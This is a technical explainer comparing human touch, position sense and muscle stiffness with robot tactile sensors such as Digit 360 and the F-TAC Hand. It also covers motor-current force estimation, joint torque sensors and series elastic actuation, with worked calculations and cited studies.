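Published resolution figures for touch sensors don't all measure the same thing. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the F-TAC Hand, which has 17 camera sensors and a stated resolution of 0.1 mm, based on ten pixels per millimetre. Telling two points apart requires at least one darker or lighter pixel between them, so the finest gap the hand could resolve is about 0.2 mm, and the soft gel blurs small features further. *Minsight* (2023) reports that its sensor resolved 0.6 mm, compared with 0.92 mm for people in the test it cites, and that the number of pixels did not limit the sensor's resolution.

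Gel sensors are bulky because the camera has to sit far enough back to capture the whole pad. For a pad of width w and a camera with a field of view of angle θ, that distance is w / (2 tan(θ/2)). Each F-TAC image covers a width of 24 mm (240 pixels at ten pixels per millimetre), so an ordinary 60° lens would have to be about 21 mm away, more than the thickness of a finger. Zhao and colleagues used a 160° lens, which reduces the calculated distance to about 2 mm. A real sensor is deeper than that because the lens, lights and gel take up space. A lens this wide also distorts the edges of the image, and the researchers had to correct the distortion.

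The parts for robot touch are cheap. *DIGIT* (2020) estimated a manufacturing cost of about $15 per sensor in batches of 1,000, including $3 for the gel. A gripper from King's College London, which Zhang (2026) describes in *新型机器人夹爪实现象鼻般的灵敏触觉*, has a silicone tip that costs about $0.66 to make, and the whole device costs less than $100. The gripper can pick up a grape or a playing card, but the smallest force it detects is 0.25 newtons, about twice the force a person uses to hold a 6-gram object.

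### Vibration pickups

Robots can sense vibration with several kinds of touch sensor. Piezoelectric film is a plastic that produces an electric charge when bent or squeezed. The charge leaks away, so the signal fades under steady pressure, much as a Pacinian ending's response does. Accelerometers measure how quickly a surface speeds up or slows down, and contact microphones pick up sound travelling through solid material. In the BioTac, vibration travels through the fluid to a pressure sensor.

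In October 2026, Carnegie Mellon University announced a robot fingertip with a strain gauge that measures how hard the finger pinches and a contact microphone that picks up vibrations from a small plastic fingernail. When the nail slides down a stack of paper cups, it bumps over each rim, so the robot can count cups it cannot see. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Researchers Give Robots a Delicate Touch* puts the cost at under $100 per fingertip, compared with $800 for a similar device made from off-the-shelf products.

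Digit 360 has microphones that can pick up differences its camera can miss. In one test, a robot tapped a water bottle that was empty, half full or full. The camera images looked nearly identical, but the vibrations differed enough to show how much water was inside.

A sensor must take at least two readings per cycle to record a vibration, so its sampling rate sets an upper limit on frequency.

| Sensor | Readings per second | Highest vibration it can record |
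|---|---|---|
| Minsight camera | 60 | 30 Hz |
| Digit 360 camera | 240 | 120 Hz |
| Munich skin cell, inside the cell | 2,500 | 1,250 Hz |
| Munich skin cell, after transmission | 250 | 125 Hz |
| Digit 360 microphones | | 10,000 Hz |

None of the cameras in the table can record vibration near 240 Hz, where people are most sensitive, but the Digit 360's microphones can record frequencies 40 times higher. Mittendorfer and Cheng's *Integrating Discrete Force Cells into Multi-modal Artificial Skin* describes the Munich cells, which are hexagonal units of robot skin. The cells sample fast enough to cover nearly the whole range of vibration that people can feel, but they pass on filtered readings at a tenth of their sampling rate, so the controller receives no information about the faster vibrations unless a cell summarizes them first.

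Even with a high sampling rate, a pickup is less useful than a Pacinian ending. It also records vibrations from the robot's own motors and gears, and it gives no information about steady pressure and little about where the contact is. It works best alongside another type of sensor, and Carnegie Mellon and Meta both use it that way.

### Human skin and robot devices compared

Some devices in the next table are commercial products. The SharpaWave is a human-sized hand from Sharpa, which announced mass production in late 2025 (RoboticsTomorrow, *AI Robotmaker Sharpa Reaches Key Milestone With Mass Production*, 2025). Fabbaloo's *SharpaWave* gives its touch specifications, and Humanoid.Guide's *SharpaWave* lists it at $50,000. The Uhand records touch data (Data Collection Online, *Changingtek Robotics Launches High-Precision Tactile Sensing Data Collection Hand, Uhand*, 2026). The Scottish company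 Touchlab sells a fingertip with a replaceable outer skin.

| | Where it senses touch | Spatial detail | Force | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human hand | Everywhere | Grooves of 1.3 mm; 0.4 mm for a single nerve fibre | Notices a change of about 0.16 N at 1 N | Most sensitive to vibration near 240 Hz |
| Digit 360 | One fingertip | 0.007 mm at the tip | Median error 0.001 N | Camera 240 images a second; vibration to 10,000 Hz |
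| F-TAC Hand | 70% of the palm side | 0.1 mm per pixel | Saturates at about 16 N per cm² | Changes its planned grasp in about 0.1 seconds |
| SoTa skin | Palm and all finger segments | 202 elements per hand | 0.02–10 N | — |
| SharpaWave (maker's figures) | Fingertips | Camera and over 1,000 elements per fingertip | Detects 0.005 N | 30 processed or 180 raw readings a second |
| Uhand (maker's figures) | Array on the hand | 2.34 taxels per cm² | Precision 0.1 N, up to 160 N | 30 readings a second |
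| Touchlab fingertip (maker's figures) | One fingertip | 19 elements | Up to 30 N per element | 200 readings a second for 16 elements |

The figures in the force column measure different things, so a buyer cannot rank the devices on them alone. The human figure is the smallest change a person notices in a force already applied, the Digit 360 figure is the typical error of a force estimate, and the SharpaWave figure is the lightest contact the sensor detects.

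Even so, robots lead in some respects. Digit 360 resolves detail more than 50 times finer than a single human nerve fibre can. A gel sensor can also capture a fine texture without moving. In *DigiTac* (2022), researchers pressed a DIGIT sensor onto a 3D-printed edge, and the texture of the plastic was just visible in the image. A person would have to slide a finger over the plastic to feel that texture.

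The robots' lead comes from separate components, though, and is mostly at the fingertip. Digit 360 senses the finest detail in the table but is only a single fingertip. SoTa covers a whole hand with fewer sensing elements than there are touch fibres in one square centimetre of human fingertip.

### Coverage and wiring

The F-TAC Hand has some of the widest coverage of any detailed touch sensor. Zhao and colleagues contrast it with the commercial Shadow hand, which measures touch at five points on less than 20% of its surface. In their design, the sensors' covers also serve as the structure of the fingers and palm, so the sensors add little bulk and the F-TAC Hand can still form all 33 standard human grasps.

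Most robot hands still have touch sensors only at the fingertips. *Physical AI* (2026) compares three setups that have no sensors on the palm or inner finger segments. If a policy lets a heavy object rest in the palm, the way people often do, the robot gets no touch signal from the load.

Sensor coverage is even thinner on the rest of the body. *Improving Sensing Coverage and Compliance of 3D-Printed Artificial Skins Through Multi-Modal Sensing* (Kohlbrenner, Escobedo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm fitted with six pieces of printed skin with 40 sensing elements. On a human arm, 40 touch fibres serve about 3 square centimetres of skin. Unlike human skin, the robot skin can detect an object before it touches the arm, because it combines capacitive sensing with small optical range finders. For avoiding collisions, 40 of these elements may be more useful than thousands that respond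 only to contact.

Engineers don't simply add more taxels because they are hard to wire and read quickly. A single grid of 480 rows and 480 columns would provide about 230,000 taxels, as many as the body has touch fibres, with only 960 wires. But reading every taxel 1,000 times a second would require 230 million readings a second, which leaves about 4 nanoseconds for each. Splitting the skin into 450 patches of 512 taxels, read in parallel, allows 2 microseconds per reading, which is enough time. However, the robot then needs 450 small circuit boards and more than 21,000 short connections, many of them close to joints that bend repeatedly.

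One way around this is to put electrodes only at the edge of a patch. The electronics pass a small current between pairs of electrodes, measure the voltages at the others, and calculate where the material's resistance has changed. Doctors use the same method, called electrical impedance tomography, to image the lungs. *Tactile-based Multimodal Fusion in Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes versions made of resistive sponge that locate contacts and estimate forces over large areas of a robot. *Toward Geometry-Scalable Whole-Body Touch for Humanoids* (2026) uses the method in a 3D-printed skin for humanoid robots.

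Using fewer wires reduces detail. A patch with n electrodes provides at most n(n − 1)/2 independent measurements, so 32 electrodes provide at most 496, however large the patch is. The image is also blurriest in the middle, far from the electrodes. The resolution is probably good enough to detect someone grabbing a robot's forearm, but too coarse for handling a key.

Companies are also trying to sell whole-body skin. Dexter (2026) reports in *Представлена первая в мире электронная кожа для всего тела робота* that the Chinese firms Hanwei Technology and Zhuoyide have presented an electronic skin for a robot's entire body, which the article calls the world's first. A product launch is weak evidence that such a skin works well or lasts.

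### The data-rate problem

Cameras reduce the number of wires but produce a lot of data. A colour camera with 640 by 480 pixels and 60 images a second, at 24 bits per pixel, produces

640 × 480 × 60 × 24 ≈ 442 million bits per second

Five fingertips produce 2.2 billion bits of data per second, more than twice what a gigabit network cable can carry. An hour of this data takes up about a terabyte uncompressed.

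Nerves transmit far less data than the five cameras. A touch fibre's electrical impulses are all identical, so the information is in which fibres fire and when. Recording whether each of the 17,000 touch fibres on the palm side of the hand fired in each millisecond would take 17 million bits per second, 1/130 of what the cameras produce.

The real figure is lower because most fibres are silent most of the time. If one fibre in ten is active and fires 50 times a second, the total is 85,000 impulses a second. Identifying which of the 17,000 fibres fired takes 15 bits, so listing every impulse takes about 1.3 million bits per second, 1,700 times less than the cameras produce. The nerves also have better timing. The cameras take a picture every 17 milliseconds, so they can miss a brief slip while sending thousands of pixels that have not changed.

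Older sensors can produce far less data. *Exploiting High Quality Tactile Sensors for Simplified Grasping* (2022) reports that a BioTac SP fingertip samples at 4,400 Hz and produces 864 bits per frame. Even if it sent a full frame with every sample, it would produce 3.8 million bits per second, less than 1% of the output of one camera. The tradeoff is that it has only 24 electrodes.

The data rate already affects products. *Physical AI* notes that the SharpaWave's processed touch signal, at 30 readings a second, fits over an ordinary 100-megabit connection, while the raw signal, at 180, needs a gigabit connection. The survey puts typical delays for robot touch at 20 to 50 milliseconds, during which a 500 Hz controller sends 10 to 25 commands to the joints. These delays are shorter than the 60 to 80 milliseconds a person takes to tighten a slipping grip, so the sensor alone does not make a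 robot slower than a person. The rest of the delay comes from processing the images and running the policy.

Researchers often discard most of the detail that touch sensors capture. When Lambeta and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize actions and materials with Digit 360, a sensor with 8.3 million taxels, they gave the network ten images for every 1.3 seconds of touch, each reduced to 14,400 pixels (120 by 120). The network also received vibration, pressure and motion signals, and it recognized actions mainly from the motion signals. The discarded resolution may matter for other tasks.

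A better solution is to process the signal where the touch happens and send on only what has changed, as the body does. Digit 360 has a small AI processor in the fingertip, which cut the time from a touch to a motor command from 2.5 to 1.2 milliseconds. Its camera still takes 4.2 milliseconds between images, so waiting for the next image can take longer than processing it. OpenTac's electronics adapt their scanning to where contact occurs and reach about 1,000 readings a second when only a small part of the skin is in use. Touchlab told TechRadar in August 2026 that it also plans to process touch on the robot's skin and transmit only the data a task needs.

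### Wear, replacement and drift

Sensitive surfaces have to be soft, so they wear out. Lambeta and colleagues found that Digit 360's dome came off its base under 40 newtons of pressing force or 20 newtons of shear. An adult's key pinch, with the thumb against the side of the index finger, is 70 to 100 newtons. The DIGIT gel can compress only 1 to 2 mm before it is damaged, while the softer TacTip can compress 6 to 8 mm but shows less detail. Zhao and colleagues left the cone out of the standard set of test shapes they pressed into their sensor because its point could have damaged the gel.

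Robot fingertip skins wear out and, unlike human skin, don't grow back. Someone has to replace them, so *Physical AI* treats them as consumables. The material is cheap, but recalibration is a larger burden. The robot needs it because a new gel, or the same gel after months of pressure, gives slightly different readings for the same touch. A glove that protects the hand from spills in a kitchen or laboratory also changes the friction and the touch signal.

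*Physical AI* points out that the manufacturers' lifetime ratings for two commercial hands are based on movement without a load, while the rating for the touch-sensitive skin is based on cycles under load. Neither kind of rating measures how long a hand can do real work before its touch readings become unreliable.

Even a small amount of drift, a slow change in a sensor's reading while the force stays the same, can matter. Soft materials can cause drift because they keep deforming under a constant load and recover slowly. Suppose a robot copied the human safety margin by gripping with 10% to 20% more than the minimum force, but its sensor read 20% too high. It would apply only 83% (1/1.2) of the force it intended, which is at or below the minimum, and the object could slip. A robot with a drifting sensor therefore has to grip harder than a person would or check for slip in some other way.

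### Standards, simulation and recorded touch

Touch sensors have no common data format, unlike cameras, whose images any computer can read regardless of the maker. Six Degrees of Robotics' *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem* reports that many participants raised this problem at a meeting of researchers, companies and standards bodies. Laboratories measure different physical quantities and store them in different ways, so potential users struggle to interpret a sensor's output and developers struggle to find users. Even two gel sensors can produce very different images of the same touch because their cameras and lights differ.

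Simulation could make up for some missing data, but touch is harder to simulate than vision because the simulator has to reproduce how a soft material bends, sticks and slides, rather than just how a scene looks. In their simulator, Zhao and colleagues modelled the lights, lens and coating of their gel sensors. They checked the results against 140 real images of 20 printed shapes, and used simulated images to train the networks that reconstruct contact shape. To model the gel, they just blurred the edges of the contact. This simple method works for an object pressed straight in, but it leaves out the friction and sideways stretching that people use to sense a coming slip.

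More detailed simulators model these effects. *Tactile Sensing in Robot Manipulation* lists ten that appeared between 2022 and 2026 and describes them as adequate for many tasks. According to the paper, the bottleneck is now transferring what a robot learns in simulation to a real sensor, which usually requires random variation during training, some real data and calibration of each sensor.

Recorded touch data is also scarce. The largest collection in that survey, FoTa, has about three million data points from 13 sensors, roughly a thousandth the size of comparable image collections. Springer Nature Communities' *Learning dexterity from humans* describes an earlier glove with 548 resistive sensors that recorded about 135,000 frames of people handling 26 objects.

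These numbers are small partly because few people have tried to record touch at scale. A hand with five cameras, each recording 60 images per second, would produce three million images in less than three hours, but most would show the same few objects or nothing. Researchers need a wide variety of contacts, recorded in a form that works for more than one sensor. Somebody has to produce each contact physically, since videos from the internet contain no touch readings.

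*Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) shows a practical effect of the shortage. The researchers found that 200 demonstrations of a task are too few for a policy to learn to interpret raw touch from scratch, and that the extra input can distract the policy from signals it already uses well. Training a separate network on touch data first and giving its output to the policy worked better than using either raw touch or no touch in 89 of 104 combinations of task and policy.

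Some teams leave touch out. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) used a robot with two SharpaWave hands but did not use their touch sensors.

Gloves may be the quickest way to collect more data, because people already handle thousands of objects a day. SoTa's designers put the same layout of 202 sensing elements on a glove and a robot hand, so that recordings from a person match what the robot will measure. Sharpa also sells a glove, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes how the company combines glove recordings with video of people to train its models. Each of these approaches ties the data to one design. A policy that learned from images of Sharpa's fingertips cannot run on a hand without touch sensors, and a company that changes its hand supplier may have to start recording again.

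## How people and robots sense their own position and force

Skin senses contact at the body's surface, but handling an object also requires knowing where the hand is and how hard the arm is pushing. People get this information from nerve endings in muscles, tendons and skin, combined with the brain's record of the commands it sends to the muscles. Robots measure their joint angles far more precisely than people can sense theirs, but most have much less information about force than people do.

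### Muscles, tendons and effort

A muscle spindle is a capsule a few millimetres long that lies alongside the ordinary fibres of a muscle and stretches with them. The review *Proprioception* describes two kinds of nerve ending inside it. Primary endings respond to the muscle's length and strongly to the speed of stretch, and their signals travel along some of the fastest sensory nerve fibres in the body. Secondary endings respond less to speed but fire more while the muscle stays stretched, so they probably signal the position of a resting limb better.

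Bending the elbow shortens the biceps and stretches the triceps. No spindle measures the joint's angle directly, and the brain seems to work it out from the difference between the two muscles' spindle signals. Stretch-sensitive fibres in the skin also contribute, especially at the fingers.

Golgi tendon organs measure force. They lie where muscle fibres join the tendon, so the muscle's pull passes through them. Because muscles throughout the arm contain them, a person can sense load at the shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingers at once.

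People also judge force by effort, which reflects the strength of the command the brain sends to the muscles. A suitcase feels heavier at the end of a long walk because tired muscles need a stronger command to hold it.

The brain also uses its own commands to interpret spindle signals. According to *Proprioception*, the nervous system continually compares these signals with the ones it expects from the planned movement. A mismatch indicates that something has disturbed the limb.

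### The tendon-vibration illusion

The best-known evidence that spindles provide the sense of position is an illusion caused by vibration. In *Proprioceptive illusions induced by muscle vibration* (1972), Goodwin, McCloskey and Matthews vibrated the tendon of the biceps or triceps at 100 Hz. Participants misjudged the angle of their elbow, by as much as 40° while the muscle was contracting. They felt that the arm was where it would be if the vibrated muscle were stretched.

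Muscle spindles can explain this because their primary endings fire once per vibration cycle at frequencies up to about 100 Hz. The brain therefore receives rapid impulses like those a longer muscle normally produces.

*Kinesthetic Senses*, a later review, reports that vibrating the elbow joint itself does not produce the illusion. This suggests that the illusion does not come from receptors in the skin or joint, which muscle vibration also shakes. Vibrating the biceps and triceps together at the same frequency does not produce it either, which fits the idea that the brain uses the difference between signals from opposing muscles.

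The illusion is usually smaller than 40°. *Proprioceptive disturbances in weightlessness revisited* describes an experiment in which Lackner and DiZio vibrated the biceps of people on an aircraft. The average error was 16.6° in level flight, 2.9° in weightlessness and 31.6° at 1.8 times normal gravity. Lackner and DiZio suggested that gravity changes how strongly the nervous system tightens the muscle fibres inside each spindle. This would alter the spindle's sensitivity, so the same muscle length could produce different signals.

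A muscle's recent history also affects position sense. When a relaxed muscle shortens, the fibres inside its spindles go slack, and the spindles fire less until a contraction takes up the slack. In *The contribution of muscle spindles to position sense*, Roach, Love and colleagues (2023) used this effect to mislead 11 blindfolded people about the angles of their elbows. The participants tensed one arm while it was bent and the other while it was straight. The experimenter then moved one arm to a new angle, and the participant tried to match that angle with the other arm.

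In the middle of the elbow's range, the participants missed by about 6°. The error reversed direction when the researchers swapped the starting positions, and it was small when both arms started in the same position. This is strong evidence that muscle spindles contribute to position sense, because other sensory receptors do not go slack as spindles do. The effect probably matters less in manual work, since tensing a muscle to 5% to 10% of its maximum avoids it.

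### How accurately people know their joint angles

Even without such tricks, people typically misjudge joint angles by several degrees. The table combines results from Roach and colleagues and three other sources. *Quantification of upper limb position sense using an exoskeleton* compares earlier measurements, and *Reliable and Rapid Robotic Assessment of Wrist Proprioception* reports a robotic test of the wrist. For *Measurement of active shoulder proprioception* (2012), Lubiatowski, Ogrodowicz and colleagues tested the shoulders of 27 healthy young adults.

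| Joint | What the person did | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow | Matched one arm with the other | 2.2° to 6.0°, depending on the size of the movement |
| Elbow | Returned the same arm to a remembered angle | Mostly under 5° |
| Wrist | Indicated the angle on a gauge | 5.9° |
| Wrist | Returned the wrist to a remembered angle | 4.7° |
| Shoulder | Returned the arm to a remembered angle | 3° to 6.1° |

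An adult's fingertips are about 45 cm from the elbow, so a 5° error at the elbow moves them by about 4 cm. People are probably more accurate in everyday tasks than in these tests. Matching one arm to the other combines the errors of both, and returning to an angle depends on memory. In everyday tasks, people can also look at their hands or feel for the edge of an object.

### Joint angles in robots

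A robot's encoders typically read a magnetic or optical pattern on a rotating part. An encoder with n bits divides a full turn into 2ⁿ steps, so a 14-bit encoder has 16,384 steps of 0.022° each. That is more than 200 times finer than a human error of 5°. At 45 cm from the axis, one step corresponds to 0.17 mm of movement.

The fingertip's actual position is less certain than this. Many encoders are on the motor side of the gearbox, where they cannot detect play between the gear teeth or bending in the arm. A tenth of a degree of play at the elbow can shift the fingertip by 0.8 mm.

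That is still excellent by human standards, but precise joint angles do not guarantee precise work. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos that robots trained on human demonstrations worked to within about 1 to 3 cm. Encoders measure only the robot's own joints, so even when they locate the fingers exactly, the robot's estimate of where the object is can be wrong.

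### Why motor current hides light contact

The cheapest way for a robot to estimate force is from the current in its motors, which the drive electronics already measure. Torque, or twisting force, is roughly proportional to current, and a gearbox multiplies it. In a simplified form of the equation in *Current as Touch* (2026), the torque left over for pushing on an object is

τ_contact = ηrkI − τ_friction − τ_motion − τ_gravity

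Here I is the current, k is the motor's torque per unit of current, r is the gear ratio and η is the gearbox's efficiency. The other terms are the torques needed to overcome friction, accelerate the arm and hold up its weight. The robot measures only I, so an error in any other term looks like a contact force.

Friction causes the most trouble when the joint is still. Suppose the gearbox at a robot's elbow has 2 newton-metres (N·m) of static friction, and the fingertip is 0.4 m from the joint. If something pushes on the fingertip at right angles to the arm with 4 newtons, it produces 1.6 N·m at the elbow. Friction can resist all of that, so the motor does not turn and the controller has no reason to change the current. The largest force that friction can hide in this way is

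F = τ / d = 2 / 0.4 = 5 newtons

Friction in a robot arm's elbow can hide a contact force of about 5 newtons, the weight of half a kilogram. The arm could press this hard on a ripe raspberry with no change in its motor current. People hold a 6-gram object with less than 0.2 newtons. Friction can hide even larger forces when the contact is nearer the joint, such as 20 newtons at 0.1 m from the elbow.

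Software can recover some of this information. Friction opposes motion, so its direction is known when the joint is turning, and the controller can subtract an estimate of it. If that estimate is within 10% of the true 2 N·m, the remaining error is at most 0.5 newtons at the fingertip. But friction also varies with speed, load, temperature and what the gears did a moment earlier. In robot hands, the tension of the cables or tendons that pull the fingers adds more uncertainty. The method in *Current as Touch* therefore learns directly from the current signal instead of calculating a force from it.

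*FACTR 2* (2026), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Waseda universities, describes a learned correction called NEXT. The researchers recorded ten minutes of a robot arm moving without touching anything, then used the recording to train a neural network to predict motor torque from recent joint positions, speeds and commands. Training took one minute. When the arm is working, NEXT subtracts the predicted torque from the measured torque and attributes the difference to contact. The nervous system similarly compares expected and actual spindle signals.

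The researchers tested NEXT on a Franka, an arm that costs about $30,000 and has torque sensors in its joints. They compared it with two earlier ways of estimating contact without such sensors. The last column of the table gives the average torque error as the equivalent force at a distance of 0.4 m.

| Method | Situation | Average error | Equivalent force at 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka's torque sensors | No contact | 0.449 N·m | 1.1 N |
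| NEXT | No contact | 0.414 N·m | 1.0 N |
| NEXT | Person pushing the arm | 0.547 N·m | 1.4 N |
| Disturbance observer | Person pushing the arm | 1.471 N·m | 3.7 N |
| FILIC | Person pushing the arm | 4.395 N·m | 11 N |

NEXT did about as well as the built-in sensors when nothing touched the arm. During contact, the researchers used the built-in sensors' readings as the reference, so the test cannot show which was closer to the true force. Either way, an error equivalent to 1 newton is too large for judging a very light touch.

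NEXT also ran on the AgileX Piper, a $2,500 arm. Its average error was only 0.018 N·m with no contact, but the arm has no force sensors to check the estimates against during contact. NEXT needs separate training for each robot model, and an accurate value for the motor's torque per unit of current to give forces in physical units.

### What a torque sensor after the gearbox adds

A joint torque sensor usually sits between the gearbox and the limb. It measures the torque that reaches the limb, so gearbox friction doesn't mask contact forces. Motor current is closer to the human sense of effort, while the torque sensor is positioned like a Golgi tendon organ, which measures the pull a muscle delivers to the tendon.

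Most such sensors use strain gauges, thin strips whose electrical resistance changes when they stretch. Engineers glue them to a metal part that twists very slightly under load. Grinberg and Ding (2025) built a low-cost version for a robot leg in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*. They tested it by hanging known weights from a lever. The sensor's typical error was 0.032 N·m, compared with 0.164 N·m for an estimate from motor current. For a force applied 0.4 m from the joint, those errors correspond to 0.08 and 0.41 newtons.

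The motor in that test had a gear ratio of only 6 to 1. Estimating the load from motor current works relatively well at such low ratios because there is less friction to distort the estimate. At higher ratios, a torque sensor has a bigger advantage.

The controller still needs a model of the arm because the sensor also measures torque from the arm's own weight and acceleration, which the controller has to subtract to find the contact force. This may be why the Franka's readings were off by 0.449 N·m when nothing touched it, while Grinberg and Ding's sensor was much more accurate in tests with a stationary lever and known weights.

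Torque sensors also make a joint more expensive and easier to damage. *FACTR 2* notes that dedicated force sensing is typically available only on expensive arms, although the price difference between a Franka and a Piper covers much more than sensors. The sensor's metal part has to twist enough to give a clear signal, which also makes it easier to break. Grinberg and Ding calculated that their sensor would bend permanently above 8.5 N·m. A force of about 21 newtons, roughly the weight of two kilograms, would reach that limit if applied 0.4 m from the joint. A larger arm needs a stronger sensor, which is less sensitive if the design is otherwise the same. Some robots instead measure force with a spring between the gearbox and the limb.

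### Force at the wrist and along the limb

A six-axis sensor at the wrist measures force in three directions and torque about three axes. It can detect a misaligned plug without interference from friction in the arm's gearboxes. *Physical AI* explains that the controller must subtract the effects of the weight and acceleration of the hand or tool beyond the sensor.

A wrist sensor still cannot measure grip force or detect contact farther up the arm. If two fingers squeeze an egg from opposite sides with 5 newtons each, the forces cancel and the sensor registers only the weight of the hand and egg. The reading would be the same at 50 newtons. If the forearm leans on a shelf, that load reaches the shoulder without passing through the wrist, so the sensor does not register it.

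Many robots have no force sensors at the joints or the end of the arm. *Minimalist Compliance Control* (2026) lists the Unitree G1 humanoid, the ALOHA research arms and the LEAP hand among them. It describes standard six-axis sensors as bulky, not very robust and prohibitively expensive. According to *FACTR 2*, adding one can cost more than the arm.

With enough sensors, a robot can work out where something touched its limb without having touch-sensitive skin there. A push on the shin of a robot leg loads both the knee and the hip, but a push on the thigh loads only the hip, so the robot can tell from the joint torques which part was touched. To find the exact spot on a leg that moves in one plane, the robot has to solve for two components of force and the position of the contact. Two joint torques are not enough to solve for three unknowns, so Grinberg and Ding added a six-axis sensor at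 the hip.

In tests on a real two-joint leg, the system located hanging weights of 50 to 500 grams with typical errors of 4 to 9 mm and estimated their force with typical errors below 0.2 newtons. This is impressive for a limb without skin, but the leg was still and carried one weight at a time. A second contact would add three more unknowns. A person's skin registers two contacts separately, while muscles and tendons register the load those contacts put on the limb.

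Missing force sensors also affect how robots learn. Brooks, a prominent critic of humanoids who runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, complains that people who teleoperate robots to record demonstrations get only crude force feedback. He says it comes mostly from the robot's hands and not from its wrists, elbows or shoulders.

*FACTR 2* suggests that this problem can be partly solved without new sensors. In a test, 20 people remotely controlled a Franka arm to wipe a surface. They found the task easier with force feedback from NEXT than with no feedback or two older kinds of feedback, and they used less force. The results were similar to those with the arm's own torque sensors.

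The force estimates also helped the researchers pick out the most useful parts of each demonstration. Giving extra weight in training to the second before contact raised average progress on five tasks to 82%, compared with 67% when only the contact itself got extra weight. Some of the value of sensing force therefore came from identifying when careful alignment mattered, so that training could emphasize those moments.

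### Reflexes and control loops

The fastest human response to a disturbed limb is the stretch reflex. Spindles detect the stretch, their signal travels to the spinal cord, and a command returns to the same muscle without passing through the brain. In the forearm this takes about 25 milliseconds, half as long as a fast correction through the cortex. The muscle then needs more time to build force.

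A robot's joint controller commonly runs about 1,000 times a second, so it can complete 25 cycles before a human stretch reflex begins. Force sensing can keep up with this rate, as Grinberg and Ding read their torque sensor 3,000 to 4,000 times a second. NEXT takes 1.76 milliseconds to produce each estimate on an ordinary processor, although its designers ran it only 100 times a second.

Contact force can build quickly during these delays. Suppose a robot hand moving at 0.2 metres per second meets a rigid wall, and the controller keeps advancing the target position at the same speed until it reacts. If the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, the force on the wall grows by 2 newtons every millisecond.

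| Response | Delay | Force on the wall by then |
|---|---|---|
| Joint loop at 1,000 Hz | 1 ms | 2 N |
| NEXT at 100 Hz | 10 ms | 20 N |
| Delay of a human stretch reflex | 25 ms | 50 N |
| Delay of a fast human correction through the cortex | 50 ms | 100 N |
| Policy that issues a command every 100 ms | 100 ms | 200 N |

A robot therefore benefits from its fast electronics only if the joint loop itself responds to force. If the robot has to wait for the policy, it reacts later than a person would. A person with an arm this stiff would also hit the wall hard, but a relaxed human arm is much softer. At 0.5 newtons per millimetre, the force reaches only 5 newtons even after a delay of 50 milliseconds.

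The calculation also leaves out the initial jolt from the moving arm. In a robot with high gear ratios, much of that jolt can come from reflected inertia, which is the motor rotor's inertia as it acts at the joint. The impact can be over before even a 1,000 Hz control loop responds.

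## Why muscles yield on contact and how series elastic actuators imitate them

When a hand hits a shelf, the arm's muscles and tendons stretch and soften the blow before the nervous system can react. Most robot arms lack this protection. A motor with a large gearbox resists a sudden push, mainly because the push has to change the speed of a fast-spinning rotor. Engineers can add a spring, use less gearing or program the motor to imitate a spring, but each reproduces only part of what muscle does.

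### How muscle resists a push

A muscle fibre contracts when protein links called cross-bridges attach to a neighbouring filament and pull. If something stretches the fibre, the attached cross-bridges stretch like springs before they let go, so the force rises at once. Physiologists call this short-range stiffness because it lasts only for a small stretch. Beyond that, the fibre gives more easily but still resists a fast stretch more than a slow one, as a shock absorber does. *Muscle prestimulation tunes velocity preflex in simulated perturbed hopping* uses the term "preflex" for the whole immediate response, which needs no nerve signal.

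Araz, Weidner and colleagues (2023), in *Muscle preflex response to perturbations in locomotion*, measured this response in nine fibres from a rat's leg muscle. They simulated a person hopping and landing on level ground or on a step 5 cm higher or lower. They then stretched the fibres as the simulation predicted for the first 30 milliseconds after landing, before a reflex could change the muscle's activity. They also repeated the stretches very slowly to separate the effects of distance and speed.

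The fibres' initial stiffness was the same for all three landings, but the force then varied with the landing. Harder landings made the fibres absorb more energy, mainly by stretching them farther and partly by stretching them faster. More active fibres were also stiffer and resisted fast stretching more strongly, so an animal could prepare for a landing by tensing its muscles in advance, and the muscles would then respond without delay. The fibres were cold, chemically treated and detached from their tendons, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives no stiffness values for a human arm.

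### How people stiffen a joint

Muscles can only pull, so every joint needs muscles on opposite sides. If both sides pull at once, their torques cancel but their stiffnesses add up:

τ = τ₁ − τ₂ and K = K₁ + K₂

A person can therefore stiffen a joint without moving it.

In *Inability to activate muscles maximally during cocontraction*, Milner, Cloutier and colleagues (1995) tested how much people can stiffen the wrist by contracting opposing muscles together. Participants held a motorized handle that pushed outward harder the farther it moved from the centre. They could keep it still only by making the wrist stiff enough to counteract that push. The researchers made the handle more unstable until each participant lost control of it. To measure stiffness, they turned the wrist by 3° and recorded the torque that resisted.

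Anguelova, de Vlugt and colleagues used a faster test on the elbow in *Cocontraction measured with short-range stiffness was higher in obstetric brachial plexus lesions* (2017), rotating the joint for about 40 milliseconds and estimating its stiffness over that time. Milner and colleagues estimate that reflexes begin to add torque at the wrist 30 to 35 milliseconds after a stretch and add the most at about 100 milliseconds, so reflexes barely affect the elbow test. The wrist measurements include reflexes because they were made later, after 150 to 200 milliseconds.

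The last column of the table converts each result to the force that would move the hand by 1 mm, assuming the force acts 0.1 m from the wrist or 0.3 m from the elbow.

| Joint and condition | Stiffness (N·m per radian) | Force to move the hand 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist, relaxed | 3.4–4.0 | 0.4 N |
| Wrist, tensed as hard as possible | 19 | 1.9 N |
| Wrist, tensed to control an unstable handle | 32 | 3.2 N |
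| Elbow, healthy people | 150 | 1.7 N |
| Elbow, people with crossed nerves | 250 | 2.8 N |

People can therefore make the wrist about eight times stiffer than it is at rest. They stiffened it more when controlling an unstable handle than when simply asked to tense up, but they still reached less than half of the 74 N·m per radian that Milner and colleagues predicted by adding the stiffness of each muscle group working alone. Both groups were less active when they pulled against each other than when they worked alone. The shortfall also appeared in efforts lasting half a second, so fatigue probably does not explain it.

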